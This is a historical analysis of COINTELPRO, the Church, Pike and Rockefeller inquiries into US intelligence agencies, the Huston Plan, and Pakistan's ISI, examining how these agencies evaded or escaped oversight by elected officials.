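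Headquarters turned down some of the field offices' proposals, approving 2,370 of 3,247, or about 73 per cent. But its supervisors judged them on usefulness and the risk of discovery, and hardly ever considered the law. Mark Felt, who had run the Bureau's Inspection Division, testified that his inspectors checked whether offices were pursuing the programme effectively, and had no instructions to watch for breaches of constitutional rights. Only one of the Bureau's witnesses had any doubts about whether the work was constitutional. The agents who carried out COINTELPRO were therefore under Hoover's tight control, but the officials responsible for overseeing him had very little control over the Bureau.

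### Trivial and dangerous actions

FBI agents mailed *Reader's Digest* articles to college administrators to urge them to be tough on protesters. Before the 1968 Democratic convention in Chicago, they filled in 217 housing forms with invented addresses, which sent demonstrators on long journeys to homes that did not exist. When an underground newspaper advertised for a pilot to drop flowers on the Pentagon, the FBI's New York office answered the ad and kept up the pretence until the publisher arrived at the airport with 200 pounds of flowers and found no pilot.

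Other actions damaged people's work or interfered with elections. The Bureau approached employers 84 times, often to have someone dismissed. It arranged a tax audit of an activist professor, timed to disrupt his planning of protests at the Chicago convention. In 1966 it tried to have California liquor inspectors raid a Democratic fund-raiser because it disapproved of two candidates attending. By the staff's count, about 18 per cent of all approved actions, and 39 per cent of those in the New Left programme, directly attacked speaking, teaching, writing or meeting.

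The most dangerous actions set armed groups against each other. The Chicago office sent an anonymous letter telling the leader of the Blackstone Rangers, a street gang, that the Black Panthers had ordered a "hit" on him. The office described shooting as "second nature" to the gang and hoped for reprisals against the Panthers' leaders. In San Diego, agents claimed credit for three assaults. In one, members of US, a rival black nationalist group, attacked a man selling the Panthers' newspaper after the Bureau had sent the group's leader an article from the paper that criticised that leader.

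Agents also spread false rumours that members of a group were police informants, even in the Black Panther Party, which by the Bureau's account had murdered two suspected informants. In February 1971 headquarters rejected one such proposal because the target might die, but it approved two similar ones the following month. George Moore, who supervised the programmes against black groups, said he knew of no deaths from this technique and, when asked if that was luck or planning, replied, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure."

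### The campaign against Martin Luther King

Attorneys general authorised only part of what the Bureau did to King. The Bureau first investigated him for alleged communist influence, and in October 1963 Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on King's home and the SCLC's offices. The Bureau also planted microphones in King's hotel rooms without seeking the attorney general's approval in advance. At a Senate hearing in 1975, committee counsel produced Hoover's May 1965 memorandum to Katzenbach about King. Counsel cited it as one of three alleged cases in which the Bureau had told Katzenbach about a microphone only afterwards.

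The Bureau then used what it had collected to try to ruin King. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* dates the campaign's planning to 23 December 1963. William Sullivan, the head of domestic intelligence, proposed promoting a new black leader. In November 1964 the Bureau mailed King tape recordings and an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself, and it tried to leak recordings to reporters. Hoover and King met on 1 December, but the campaign continued until King's murder in April 1968. The Bureau then tried to discredit his memory.

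Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on King, but not the campaign to harass and discredit him. Katzenbach called that campaign "unlawful and reprehensible" and said its extent had shocked him. The Bureau had filed much of it as an ordinary investigation rather than under COINTELPRO, though mailing tapes to King served no investigative purpose. Even an overseer who knew about COINTELPRO and asked for all its files would therefore have missed many of the worst actions against King.

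King also became a formal COINTELPRO target in the last weeks of his life. In March 1968 headquarters told field offices to prevent the rise of a "messiah" who could unify black militants, and it named King as a candidate. It conceded that he was nonviolent but argued that he might change his mind. The agent who drafted the instruction had objected to including the SCLC, and Moore later admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why it was included.

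### Who outside the Bureau knew

When headquarters launched the Black Nationalist programme in 1967, it told field offices that "under no circumstances" should anyone outside the Bureau learn of it. But after the programmes became public, the Bureau maintained that its superiors had known about them. At the committee's request, it searched its files for evidence. The documents it found partly support the claim for two of the five programmes.

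The evidence that officials outside the FBI were told about COINTELPRO is strongest for the Communist Party programme. In May 1958 Hoover wrote to Attorney General William Rogers and to one of President Eisenhower's assistants about a programme "designed to promote disruption" within the party. He mentioned anonymous mailings of anti-communist literature and informants who stirred up arguments. That November he briefed Eisenhower's Cabinet. His prepared text covered the same methods, along with tax investigations of party officials and forged party documents. In January 1961 he sent the incoming Kennedy administration a five-page memorandum on the party. One paragraph mentioned a "carefully planned program of counterattack".

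Hoover's notes for the House Appropriations subcommittee, which approved the Bureau's budget, were more explicit. The notes for one hearing in 1962 described "disruptive techniques and psychological warfare" and explained how agents got halls to cancel communist meetings, packed audiences with opponents and supplied reporters with embarrassing questions. Nobody transcribed these secret sessions, and someone had crossed out parts of the notes by hand, so Hoover may have said less than he had prepared, or more. If he read the notes out, the subcommittee knew roughly what the Bureau was doing to communists and kept funding it.

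The evidence is thinner for the White Hate programme. In September 1965 Hoover wrote to Katzenbach and to an assistant of President Johnson that the Bureau was "seizing every opportunity to disrupt" the Klan. As a typical example, he said the Bureau had told an insurance company about a Klan kickback scheme, which an ordinary police force might also have done. Katzenbach replied the next day, praising the Bureau's penetration of the Klan and regretting that publicity would spoil the work. The Bureau treated this letter as approval of COINTELPRO. Katzenbach later said he remembered neither letter and had never heard the programme's name while in office.

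In December 1967 Hoover sent Attorney General Ramsey Clark a ten-page memorandum on the Klan. A sentence on the eighth page mentioned removing the Klan's state leaders and "provoking scandal" through informants. Clark testified that he either did not read it or did not read it carefully. Cartha DeLoach, a senior aide to Hoover, testified that he had also described COINTELPRO to Clark in general terms in person. Clark denied it, and the Bureau found no record of the conversation, though DeLoach habitually wrote up such conversations. In 1969 Clark's successor, John Mitchell, received a single page in which the Bureau promised the "maximum possible neutralization" of the Klan.

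The Justice Department once handled evidence of the programme without realising it. The Bureau had sent Klansmen a forged letter in which an invented disciplinary committee suspended their national leader, Robert Shelton. Shelton complained to the postal authorities and to the FBI, whose agents told him they had no jurisdiction. The Post Office passed his complaint to the department's Criminal Division as an apparent quarrel within the Klan. The Bureau discreetly asked what the Post Office planned to do, but told neither the Post Office nor the Criminal Division that it had written the letter. Once discovery seemed unlikely, the Bureau prepared a second letter.

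The Bureau could not prove that it had told anyone outside the Bureau about its Socialist Workers Party, Black Nationalist and New Left programmes. The unit chief said he had written notes for Hoover's briefings, and so was certain that Hoover had briefed every president and attorney general in person. But he could not remember the dates or subjects, and the Bureau could not find the notes. In these three programmes, the Bureau also most often targeted nonviolent groups or used methods that could get people hurt.

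None of the documents about the other two programmes mentioned a technique that risked physical, emotional or economic harm. The officials who received them knew enough to ask questions, but not enough to understand what they would be approving. The Church Committee found no record that any of them asked for more details or objected, and the Bureau took their silence as permission.

That permission meant little, because officials cannot approve methods that nobody has described to them. But Hoover learned from their silence that he could mention disruption to a president's staff, an attorney general or a congressional subcommittee without being asked to explain.

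### Two attorneys general

The opening section's inequality includes p, the chance that overseers detect an agency's disobedience, and q, the chance that they punish what they detect. Clark testified that he had been too busy to know what the Bureau was doing, which means p was low. Katzenbach testified that he could not have stopped the Bureau anyway, given political reality, which means q was low too. If each chance were one in ten, Hoover's expected penalty would have been only a hundredth of the full one.

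Both men had a motive to describe their position as hopeless. Clark had the memorandum and could have read it, so p was low partly because of his own inattention. Katzenbach never tested q on COINTELPRO because, by his own account, he did not know about it. But he had a good answer to the Bureau's claim that its superiors had approved, asking why the FBI would have sought permission from attorneys general who did not share Hoover's politics and would have condemned the methods. A full request would have raised p to 1, so it was safer for Hoover to send a vague memorandum and not wait for a reply.

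In *Testimony of Ramsey Clark*, Clark urged Congress to make COINTELPRO-style disruption a crime and to specify in law what every investigator may and may not do.

### The burglary and the end of the programmes

On the night of 8 March 1971, burglars calling themselves the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into the Bureau's small office in Media, Pennsylvania. According to HeinOnline's *COINTELPRO* (2026), they took more than 1,000 documents. They mailed documents anonymously to newspapers. Some of the documents were headed COINTELPRO, a word nobody outside the Bureau had known.

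Seven weeks later, on 27 April, the Bureau ended the programmes for what it called "security reasons". The order still allowed field offices to propose similar actions one at a time in "exceptional circumstances", and to file them under the individual case. When the Church Committee asked about later actions, the Bureau first reported none, then found two. The committee discovered a third, in which the Bureau had given friendly newspapers information about a lawyer's political background. Nobody could say how many more there were without searching over 500,000 case files.

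NBC reporter Carl Stern sued for more documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. Katzenbach and Clark had both helped draft that law. The Justice Department released some of the documents in the autumn of 1973, and in January 1974 Attorney General William Saxbe asked a senior official, Henry Petersen, to lead a review.

Burglars and a reporter exposed COINTELPRO before the Justice Department examined it. Katzenbach told the committee that only a congressional investigation could have revealed the Bureau's abuses. The Senate had the power to obtain the full files and question the agents, but Hoover himself may have told earlier House members about the Communist Party programme, and they had done nothing. Congress investigated only after Hoover had died and outsiders had made COINTELPRO's name public.

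### A review that relied on the Bureau

Petersen's committee included FBI agents as well as Justice Department lawyers. The lawyers worked from Bureau summaries that left out the targets' names and affiliations, and they could compare only a sample with the original files. The committee twice asked the Bureau for documents showing that outside officials had known of the programmes. Both times the Bureau replied that it had none, but it found some as the report was about to go to press. A later search of field offices turned up five operations that the committee had not known about, including 37 actions against groups that wanted independence for Puerto Rico.

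The committee concluded that many actions had exceeded the Bureau's authority and interfered with free speech. It still advised against a criminal investigation, partly because Hoover had approved the programmes, the public had demanded action, and the committee considered the interference "insubstantial". It reached that last judgment by dividing the actions into categories and pointing out how small each category was. Anonymous letters to spouses made up perhaps 1 per cent of the total, but that percentage does not measure the harm to a couple who received one.

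The department's Civil Rights Division refused to endorse the conclusion, despite heavy pressure from senior officials. After briefly reviewing some of the material, it found apparent technical violations but no basis for charging particular people. It warned that more facts might change its view. By contrast, Charles Colson, a former aide to President Nixon, had spent seven months in jail for creating prejudicial publicity against a criminal defendant. The Bureau had done much the same to a Klan leader in 1966, when it sent news stories about him to the judges hearing his appeal.

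The department also had a conflict of interest, because it depended on the Bureau every day and was defending the Bureau in court against people who had obtained their COINTELPRO files and sued. Petersen's committee recommended that the attorney general forbid any such programme without his prior approval, but Saxbe never issued the order. Clarence Kelley, the FBI's director since 1973, defended the programmes and said that for the Bureau to do less would have been "an abdication of its responsibilities".

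In April 1976 Saxbe's successor, Edward Levi, set up another committee to notify people who did not yet know that the Bureau had improperly harmed them. Its lawyers were to read the original files, which no Justice Department lawyer had reviewed since the first programme began nearly twenty years earlier.

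## What the Church Committee found, and whether the agencies were out of control

The Justice Department reviewed only what the FBI had done under COINTELPRO. By the time Levi's lawyers began reading the files in 1976, two committees of Congress and a presidential commission had investigated other agencies too. They found that the CIA, the NSA and the Army had also secretly watched Americans, but they disagreed about who was to blame.

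### How the inquiries began

On 22 December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had run a large spying operation against Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The 1947 law that created the CIA barred it from "internal security functions", because Congress did not want a secret police. President Gerald Ford asked the CIA's director, William Colby, for an explanation, and Colby confirmed that Hersh's report was based on real operations. Colby could answer quickly because his predecessor, James Schlesinger, had told CIA staff in May 1973 to report anything they had done that might be improper. Their reports filled nearly 700 pages and became known as the "Family Jewels".

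In January 1975 Ford set up a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller. Ford then told visiting newspaper editors that he wanted to keep the inquiry away from matters such as assassination plots, and his remark drew attention to the plots. On 27 January the Senate created the committee that Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, would lead. The CIA had never before faced hostile congressional committees, as Haines points out in *Looking for a Rogue Elephant*, a history published by the agency.

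The House set up its own committee in February but lost five months to a quarrel over the chairman, Lucien Nedzi, who also ran the House subcommittee that was supposed to oversee the CIA. In June the *New York Times* revealed that Colby had briefed Nedzi two years earlier on the agency's own list of abuses, and that Nedzi had neither acted nor told the other members. In July the House started again with a new committee under Otis Pike. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who became a critic of the agency, describes the quarrel in his introduction to *The Unexpurgated Pike Report* (1992).

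### What the White House held back

Ford promised to cooperate but preferred not to put the promise in writing. A briefing paper prepared for him argued that American intelligence should stay partly "cloaked in mystery and held in awe". According to the National Security Archive (2015), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the White House marked up Church's first request to the CIA in late March. The handwriting appears to be that of Richard Cheney, then a deputy chief of staff. The White House refused eleven of the twenty special studies Church wanted, including the review of the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba.

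The CIA sorted its papers by sensitivity, and investigators could take away only the least sensitive ones intact. They received others redacted, or had to read them at the agency in what officials called "fondling files". They got only briefings on papers to and from the president. In May the White House told Colby to discuss covert action only with Church and his Republican vice-chairman, John Tower, and only in general terms.

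These restrictions loosened during the year. *The President's Office*, a chapter of the Church Committee's final report, records that the committee became the first congressional inquiry to see the proceedings of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy. Pike's staff used a subpoena to read every high-level approval of covert action since 1965.

The agencies still influenced what the public could read. The Church Committee removed three chapters from its *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976) at the agencies' request, though senators could consult the full text. In January 1976 the House voted to withhold Pike's report until the White House had censored it. Somebody gave a copy to the CBS reporter Daniel Schorr, and the *Village Voice* printed most of it in February. The published evidence is stronger on what the agencies did at home, because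 the Senate cut material from the volume on foreign and military work.

### How many people the agencies watched

FBI headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, and it had opened 65,000 of them in 1972 alone. A typical file covered more than one person or group. The CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million first-class letters between 1953 and 1973, and built a computer index of almost 1.5 million names from them. One intercepted letter was addressed to Richard Nixon, then running for president. The FBI itself opened at least 130,000 letters before it stopped in 1966, but it kept receiving the results of the CIA's mail opening.

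From 1967 to 1973, the CIA gathered intelligence on American citizens under Operation CHAOS. It indexed some 300,000 people and kept separate files on about 7,200 Americans and more than 100 domestic groups. Under a secret arrangement with three telegraph companies, the NSA and its predecessors obtained millions of private telegrams sent to, from or through the United States between 1947 and 1975. The NSA also picked out the international messages of Americans whose names other agencies had supplied for its "watch lists".

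Army intelligence created files on an estimated 100,000 Americans between the mid-1960s and 1971. It collected any information that related "even remotely" to people or groups active in places where riots might break out. Its agents went to a Halloween party for primary-school children in Washington because they thought a local dissident might be there, and to a priests' conference on birth control. The tax authorities kept files on more than 11,000 people and groups, and chose some of them for tax investigations on political grounds.

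The agencies got little of use from most of this. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, studied the FBI's 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974. The Church Committee reported the office's estimate that only 1.3 per cent of them, about 230 cases, led to a prosecution and conviction. The auditors also looked at advance warning, which is a fairer test of an agency that exists to prevent attacks. They found that the FBI had learned of any activity in advance, legal or illegal, in only about 2 per cent of cases, and most of what it learned concerned speeches, meetings and demonstrations.

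The FBI protested that the study concentrated on individuals and neglected groups. It could also cite informants who had exposed a plan to ambush police officers and another to dynamite two city blocks, and a routine file search that had led to the discovery of a plot to kill a visiting head of state. These cases justify investigating violent groups, but they do little to justify keeping files on hundreds of thousands of other people.

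### Rogue elephant or obedient servant

The Senate had told the committee to find out how well the executive supervised the agencies, because people were already arguing about whether the agencies were out of control. Church suggested that the agencies might be like a rogue elephant, one that has left the herd and attacks at will.

The Pike Committee came to the opposite conclusion, that the CIA, "far from being out of control", had been "utterly responsive" to the president and his national security adviser. Its staff had studied ten years of decisions by the Forty Committee, a group of senior officials who reviewed covert action abroad. The CIA had submitted 88 per cent of the proposals. But people outside the agency had thought of most of the secret armies and arms shipments, and presidents or their advisers had ordered some operations over the CIA's objections. In one allied country,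 the American ambassador obtained about $10 million to influence an election and took control of who received it, although the CIA's station chief had cabled headquarters that "money is not the problem".

Pike's evidence cannot settle the question for every kind of activity. The Forty Committee often voted by telephone, and it met formally once in 1972 and not at all in the next two years. The CIA's director also decided which of the agency's projects were politically sensitive enough to submit for approval. A study of approved projects can therefore show that the CIA carried out orders, but not what it did without asking. It also provides little evidence about the opening of Americans' mail.

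The Rockefeller Commission's *Summary of Findings, Conclusions, and Recommendations* divided the blame. It judged most of the CIA's domestic activities lawful but found others improper, including some that were plainly unlawful. Presidents had directly or indirectly started or ordered some of the improper activities. It also found that nobody outside the CIA had the specific job of checking whether its activities were proper. For more than twenty years, the Justice Department had let the CIA decide whether to refer its own employees' suspected crimes to prosecutors.

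The Church Committee's April 1976 report dropped Senator Church's earlier comparison of the CIA to a rogue elephant. It called the agencies' concealment inexcusable, and the absence of oversight by presidents and Congress "equally inexcusable". It also found that officials inside the agencies had properly authorised nearly all the activities it examined, so officers had generally been following their chiefs' orders. It remained unclear whether the chiefs had themselves been acting on orders.

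The doctrine of "plausible denial" makes it harder to tell whether the agencies were out of control. Officials planned covert action abroad so that the government could disown it and the president could avoid embarrassment. Richard Helms, a former CIA director, described the review committee as a "circuit-breaker" that protected the president from failures. Bromley Smith, who had served on the National Security Council's staff, said that presidents were not told about some authorised operations. Henry Kissinger, however, testified that the president had personally approved every covert operation during Kissinger's time in Washington, and almost certainly before then. If Smith was right, a file that does not mention the president might mean that the CIA deceived him, or that his staff kept him uninformed to protect him.

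### The programmes compared

| Programme | Who began or ran it | What overseers knew | Did it continue after an order to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI detention list, from 1939 | FBI | Attorney General Biddle knew of the list, but not that it survived under a new name | Yes, after Biddle's order of 1943 |
| COINTELPRO, 1956–71 | FBI | Partial accounts of two of the five programmes | No order before burglars exposed it |
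| CIA mail opening, 1953–73 | CIA | A postmaster general approved photographing envelopes; Nixon was told that opening had ended | No direct order; it continued after Nixon withdrew the Huston Plan in 1970 |
| NSA telegrams and watch lists, 1947–75 | NSA, with names from other agencies | NSA concealed its interception from Nixon | No direct order; the watch lists grew after 1970 |
| CHAOS, 1967–73 | CIA, while presidents pressed for proof of foreign influence on protesters | The White House received a CIA report on radicals in 1969 | No order; CIA's internal review led to its end |
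| Army surveillance, mid-1960s to 1971 | Army, while the Justice Department sought warnings of riots | A Justice Department unit drew on all agencies' reports | No outside order before the press exposed it |
| Wiretaps on White House staff and journalists, to 1971 | FBI, for Nixon and Kissinger | The White House received the results | No order to defy |

The table has only one clear case, from 1943, of an agency disobeying a direct order to stop. More often the agency began without asking, or asked for something small and then did more. In 1954 the CIA told Postmaster General Arthur Summerfield that it wanted to photograph the outsides of envelopes in New York, and he agreed. Within about a year it was opening the letters, without going back to him.

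Some overseers made concealment easy. The CIA wanted to tell Postmaster General Edward Day that it was opening mail. When he heard that the agency had a secret to tell him, he replied, "I would rather not know anything about it." John Rooney, who chaired the House subcommittee that approved the FBI's budget, said on television in 1971 that the Bureau had given him information about Martin Luther King from wiretaps or other sources. When the interviewer asked if that was proper, he answered, "Why not?"

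Other officials did ask, and the FBI lied to them. In 1964 several reporters told the Justice Department that the Bureau was offering them damaging material about King. Burke Marshall, who ran the department's Civil Rights Division, asked the Bureau for a report. An official replied that Hoover wanted Marshall to know he was a "damned liar". Katzenbach confronted Cartha DeLoach, Hoover's aide, who denied it. Katzenbach and Marshall then told President Johnson, who promised to contact Hoover, but neither knew whether he did. The FBI had deceived its superiors, but they took the matter no further even though they had several independent reports that its denials were false.

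The threat of exposure restrained the agencies more than supervision did. When Senator Edward Long began looking into wiretapping and other intrusive methods in 1965, the CIA considered suspending its mail opening, but it carried on after the chief postal inspector predicted that the inquiry would "soon cool off". Long promised not to embarrass the FBI and agreed not to call its witnesses. The Army first tried to curb its domestic surveillance in June 1970, after a magazine article prompted two congressional committees to schedule hearings. The NSA ended the telegram programme in May 1975, partly because it was producing little and partly because Church's committee was asking about it.

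Agency officials stopped a few programmes themselves. In 1963 the CIA's inspector general objected to a project that secretly gave people drugs without their consent. Helms wanted to continue, but the agency's acting director froze the tests, and CIA officials later testified that the tests never resumed. The committee relied mainly on that testimony because the agency had destroyed the project's files in 1973. In August 1973 Donald Alexander, the new head of the tax service, abolished the unit that kept political files once he understood its work. His administrators had not fully explained the unit when he asked about it on his second day in the job.

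### The Huston Plan

In 1969 President Nixon wanted evidence that foreign communists were behind the student protests. The agencies found little, and his staff concluded that they weren't looking hard enough. Tom Charles Huston, a young White House lawyer who had recently left Army intelligence, took up the matter with William Sullivan, the FBI's head of domestic intelligence. Sullivan resented the limits that Hoover had imposed on the Bureau since the mid-1960s, including a 1966 ban on burglaries. He and Huston wanted the president to overrule Hoover.

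On 5 June 1970 Nixon met the heads of the FBI, CIA, NSA and Defense Intelligence Agency and asked them to report on gaps in their intelligence and how to close them. All four signed a 43-page report on 25 June. The section on mail correctly stated that opening letters was illegal but falsely stated that the practice had stopped, and it offered Nixon the option of resuming it. The report also left out the NSA's watch lists.

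Huston recommended that Nixon choose the options that relaxed the rules most. They would have let the agencies open mail, break into the homes of dissenters, tap more telephones and recruit more informants on campuses. Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, told Huston on 14 July that the president had approved. Huston sent instructions to the agencies on 23 July, and the White House recalled them four days later. Nixon later told the committee in writing that he had withdrawn the plan because it might become public and bring criticism in the press.

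The CIA kept opening letters until 1973. The Church Committee found that other parts of the plan also went ahead in some form. The agencies sent the NSA more names for its watch lists, which were longest in 1973. The FBI lowered the minimum age of its campus informants. In March 1971 Helms and the NSA's director, Noel Gayler, urged Attorney General John Mitchell to relax the restrictions that Nixon had decided to keep.

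Nixon never ordered the CIA to stop, so it had no such order to defy. Because the CIA had falsely reported that the program was over, he believed there was nothing to stop and only withdrew permission to restart it. In terms of the opening section's inequality, the CIA kept p, the chance that overseers would detect its disobedience, close to zero by writing the only account of its work that the president saw.

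Nixon was also trying to misuse the agencies. He approved spying on domestic dissenters with methods he knew were illegal, and this later became the core of the House Judiciary Committee's second article of impeachment against him. Huston testified that nobody involved had objected that opening mail or burglary was illegal or unconstitutional. The Church Committee's record of the affair, assembled from more than 40 interviews, also complicates the case against Hoover. His independence had allowed COINTELPRO, but his limits on burglary and wiretapping were among the obstacles Huston and Sullivan most wanted to remove.

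### The work that presidents asked for

The White House often asked the agencies for political favours, so they did not need to hide these from it. Under Truman, the FBI told the White House about labour unions' negotiating plans and journalists' publishing plans. Johnson had the FBI compare senators' speeches on Vietnam with the Communist Party's position, and search its files for information on leading senators who opposed the war. Nixon authorised wiretaps that produced political and personal information, including some about a Supreme Court justice.

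Presidents also affected what the agencies told them. Johnson had already decided that communists were important in the antiwar protests. The FBI's reports stressed communist attempts to influence the movement and played down the fact that the vast majority of demonstrators were not under communist control. An agency that slants its reports to please a president is misleading him, but it is hardly going rogue.

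Asking the agencies for political favours made it harder for officials to discipline them for acting on their own. The committee argued that officials who accepted reports on their critics' private lives "could not credibly hold the Bureau to a high ethical standard". In the inequality, such favours lowered q, the chance that overseers would punish what they discovered. Huston himself came to see how security work could turn political, and told the committee that agents might move from "the kid with a bomb" to a kid with a picket sign, and then to a kid with the opposing candidate's bumper sticker.

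"Rogue elephant" therefore poorly describes covert action abroad, where the CIA mostly did what presidents wanted, and the FBI's political errands. It fits mail opening and COINTELPRO better, because the agencies chose the targets and methods and hid the worst of what they did. Even in those cases, overseers had often received a warning and not acted on it. The record supports the Senate's final verdict more than Pike's verdict or Church's early one, but the Senate spread the blame so widely that its verdict can obscure whether an agency deceived a president or did what he wanted.

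In the summer of 1970, the agency heads hid from Nixon that the CIA was opening Americans' letters. Telling him the truth would not have protected the people who wrote them, because Nixon approved the practice nineteen days after the agency heads signed their report.

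## How Pakistan's ISI stays beyond elected governments

Pakistan's ISI has relied much less on secrecy than the American agencies did. Elected leaders have often known, or had good reason to suspect, that it was working against them. They could do little about it because the ISI's officers belong to an army that can remove a government.

### The prime minister's agency, run by generals

On paper, the ISI is an ordinary arm of the state. The South Asia specialist Frédéric Grare (2015) explains in *The Challenges of Civilian Control Over Intelligence Agencies in Pakistan* that no law gives it special powers or exempts it from the courts. It acts under the federal government's general executive authority, can arrest people only through the police and with a magistrate's warrant, and needs special permission to monitor telephones. According to Masood (2008) in *Govt withdraws notification on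 ISI*, its charter makes it accountable to the prime minister through the defence ministry.

Career army officers run the ISI. A lieutenant general heads the agency and major generals lead its main wings. Prime ministers have twice tried to choose their own director. Benazir Bhutto nominated Shamsur Rahman Kallue in 1989 and Nawaz Sharif nominated Ziauddin Butt in 1998, but the armed forces marginalised both men, so neither appointment gave the prime minister control of the agency. Grare adds that most governments have left the question alone for fear of alienating the military.

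Elected ministers also have little insight into the ISI's finances. When the government tried to put the agency under a civilian ministry in 2008, the military analyst Ayesha Siddiqa told Time that the change would have opened its finances and operations to scrutiny.

The arrangement has recently become tighter, because the ISI's current chief, Lieutenant General Asim Malik, is also the government's national security adviser. In September 2026 he reportedly received another year in both posts, according to Daily Pakistan's *DG ISI Asim Malik reportedly gets One-Year Extension as spymaster, NSA* (2026). A prime minister who wants independent advice on what the ISI is doing would have to get it from someone other than his own security adviser.

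### What the Afghan war added

The ISI grew powerful through the war in Afghanistan. After the Soviet Union invaded in 1979, the United States sent covert aid to the Afghan resistance, the mujahedin, mainly through the ISI, which also recruited and trained some of the fighters itself. After the Soviets left, the ISI helped bring the Taliban to power and built close links with Pakistani jihadist groups that fought India in the disputed territory of Kashmir.

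This work gave the agency armed clients and a foreign partner that dealt with it directly, and the partnership outlasted the war. In 2009 Grare complained that Western governments were undermining Pakistan's civilian leaders by telling them to stop their agencies supporting extremists while continuing to work with those agencies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan's Government Must Reform Intelligence Agencies, Reassert Civilian Control* (2009), which summarises his proposals, also recommends finding supply routes to Afghanistan that avoid Pakistan, so that NATO would need the army and the ISI less.

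Pakistani officials denied that the ISI still helped militants. In July 2008 Afghanistan and India accused the agency of involvement in the bombing of the Indian embassy in Kabul, and American officials reportedly showed Pakistan evidence that some ISI officers were working with the Haqqani network, a Taliban faction. Prime Minister Yousuf Raza Gilani dismissed the claims. Hameed Gul, a former ISI chief, said the agency had gone through a "thorough cleansing" since his day and that nobody at the top had links to militants, though "perhaps at the lower level there are some incidents". Others pointed out that suicide bombers had attacked buses carrying ISI staff the year before.

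### Twenty-four hours in July 2008

Pakistan elected a civilian government in February 2008, after more than eight years under General Pervez Musharraf, who stayed on as president until that August. The Pakistan People's Party (PPP) led the new coalition. Benazir Bhutto, the party's leader, had been assassinated two months before the vote.

On Saturday 26 July, as Gilani set off for Washington, the government announced it was placing the ISI and the civilian Intelligence Bureau under the "administrative, financial and operational control" of the interior ministry. Asif Ali Zardari, Bhutto's widower and the leader of the PPP, said nobody could now claim the agency was outside the elected government's control.

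The army and the government exchanged messages throughout Saturday night. Senator Mushahid Hussain, an ally of Musharraf, said that senior generals telephoned the prime minister twice to warn him that the order would "create problems". On Sunday, less than a day after the first notification, the government issued a second while Gilani's party was stopping over in London. The government said that people had misunderstood the first notification, that it had only been about coordination, and that the ISI would "continue to function under the prime minister". Sources told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that the reversal followed "immense pressure from defence circles".

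The army acknowledged its part. Its spokesman, Major General Athar Abbas, said that nobody had consulted the army chief, that the military had discussed the order with the government, and that "our position was accepted". He argued that the interior ministry could not have managed such a large organisation, and that in Britain and India the intelligence services report to the prime minister. He was wrong about Britain, where MI5 answers to the home secretary. On 5 August the government issued a third document, which neither confirmed nor cancelled the original order. Dawn (2008) reported that the prime minister was holding the order "in abeyance" until further deliberations.

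The civilians arguably deserve blame. They had not consulted parliament or their smaller coalition partners, and the PPP's own spokesman did not know who had made the decision. Many Pakistanis thought it was meant to please Washington. The order would also have given both agencies to Rehman Malik, the prime minister's adviser on the interior, and Hussain accused the PPP of trying to turn the ISI into "a partisan political instrument", which was a reasonable fear. Hussain and the information minister, Sherry Rehman, both insisted that the ISI was already under civilian control because it reported to the prime minister.

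But a badly prepared order from a prime minister is still an order, and the usual remedy is to prepare a better one. If Gilani had controlled the ISI, he could have moved it to another ministry, as he could the postal service. The army did not need to disobey him, because he withdrew the order before anyone had to carry it out.

In the opening section's inequality, the expected penalty for disobedience is p × q × L. The ISI's director has two superiors, so he faces two such penalties. Suppose the prime minister and the army chief give him conflicting orders, each is 90 per cent likely to notice if he disobeys, and dismissal and disgrace would be a loss of 100. If the prime minister has only a 2 per cent chance of enforcing a punishment, the expected penalty for defying him is 0.9 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.8. If the army chief's chance is 50 per cent, the expected penalty for defying him is 45. The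 figures are invented, but they show why better information about the ISI would not have helped Gilani much. Even if he had been certain to notice disobedience, the expected penalty for defying him would have risen only from 1.8 to 2.

Feaver's theory leaves out countries like Pakistan in 2008, where ministers had to work out what the generals might do to *them*. The army had overthrown Sharif only nine years earlier. Grare attributes that coup to Sharif's signing of a peace declaration with India while the military was preparing an incursion into Indian-held territory.

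### Money for the 1990 election

Elected politicians helped bring the ISI into domestic politics. According to Nisar Memon, a former information minister, the agency dealt only with external security until the 1970s, when Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gave it an internal role focused on politicians. It later worked against his daughter, Benazir.

The best evidence of this concerns the 1990 election. About $6.5 million went from Mehran Bank to General Mirza Aslam Beg, then the army chief. Police arrested the bank's president in 1994 for siphoning off its money, and the interior minister raised the affair in the National Assembly the following month. In 1997 Asghar Khan, a retired head of the air force, petitioned the Supreme Court to rule on the payment. Beg admitted at the hearing that he had made the money available to the ISI and to Military Intelligence, the army's own service, for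 "authorized purposes". Some of it paid for covert operations, and some went to an alliance of conservative and religious parties that opposed Benazir Bhutto. Sharif's party received some of the money.

Beg had earlier said that the ISI customarily supported election candidates "under the direction of the chief executives", or heads of government. If so, the ISI was acting as a political police for whoever held office. But in 2008 Asad Durrani, a former ISI chief, told the BBC that he was personally responsible for distributing money to Bhutto's opponents. He had seen her govern and "thought it would be better if the lady did not come to power." By his account, a general decided which politicians voters should be steered away from. (Time dates his payments to the 1993 election, but the court case concerned 1990.)

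The case stalled for years and resumed only after civilians returned to office in 2008. The Supreme Court condemned the main participants in October 2012, twenty-two years after the election. By then Bhutto was dead, and the army had overthrown Sharif, who had benefited from the money.

### Protests and the press

Grare expected the judgment to make the agencies more discreet. Within two months, Tahirul Qadri, a Canadian cleric of Pakistani origin, arrived with ample funds from an unclear source to campaign against corrupt candidates. He demanded that Zardari, by then president, resign and that the military take part in the caretaker government. Many Pakistani observers saw his campaign as an attempt to postpone the 2013 election indefinitely. The government made no concessions, and the election went ahead.

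Qadri returned in August 2014 alongside Imran Khan, whose party had lost the 2013 election and whom Grare describes as a favourite of the security establishment. Tens of thousands of their supporters paralysed Islamabad and demanded that Sharif, who was prime minister again, resign. The army then stepped in to mediate. Sharif had wanted better relations with India. He stayed in office, but Grare thinks the military regained control of foreign policy.

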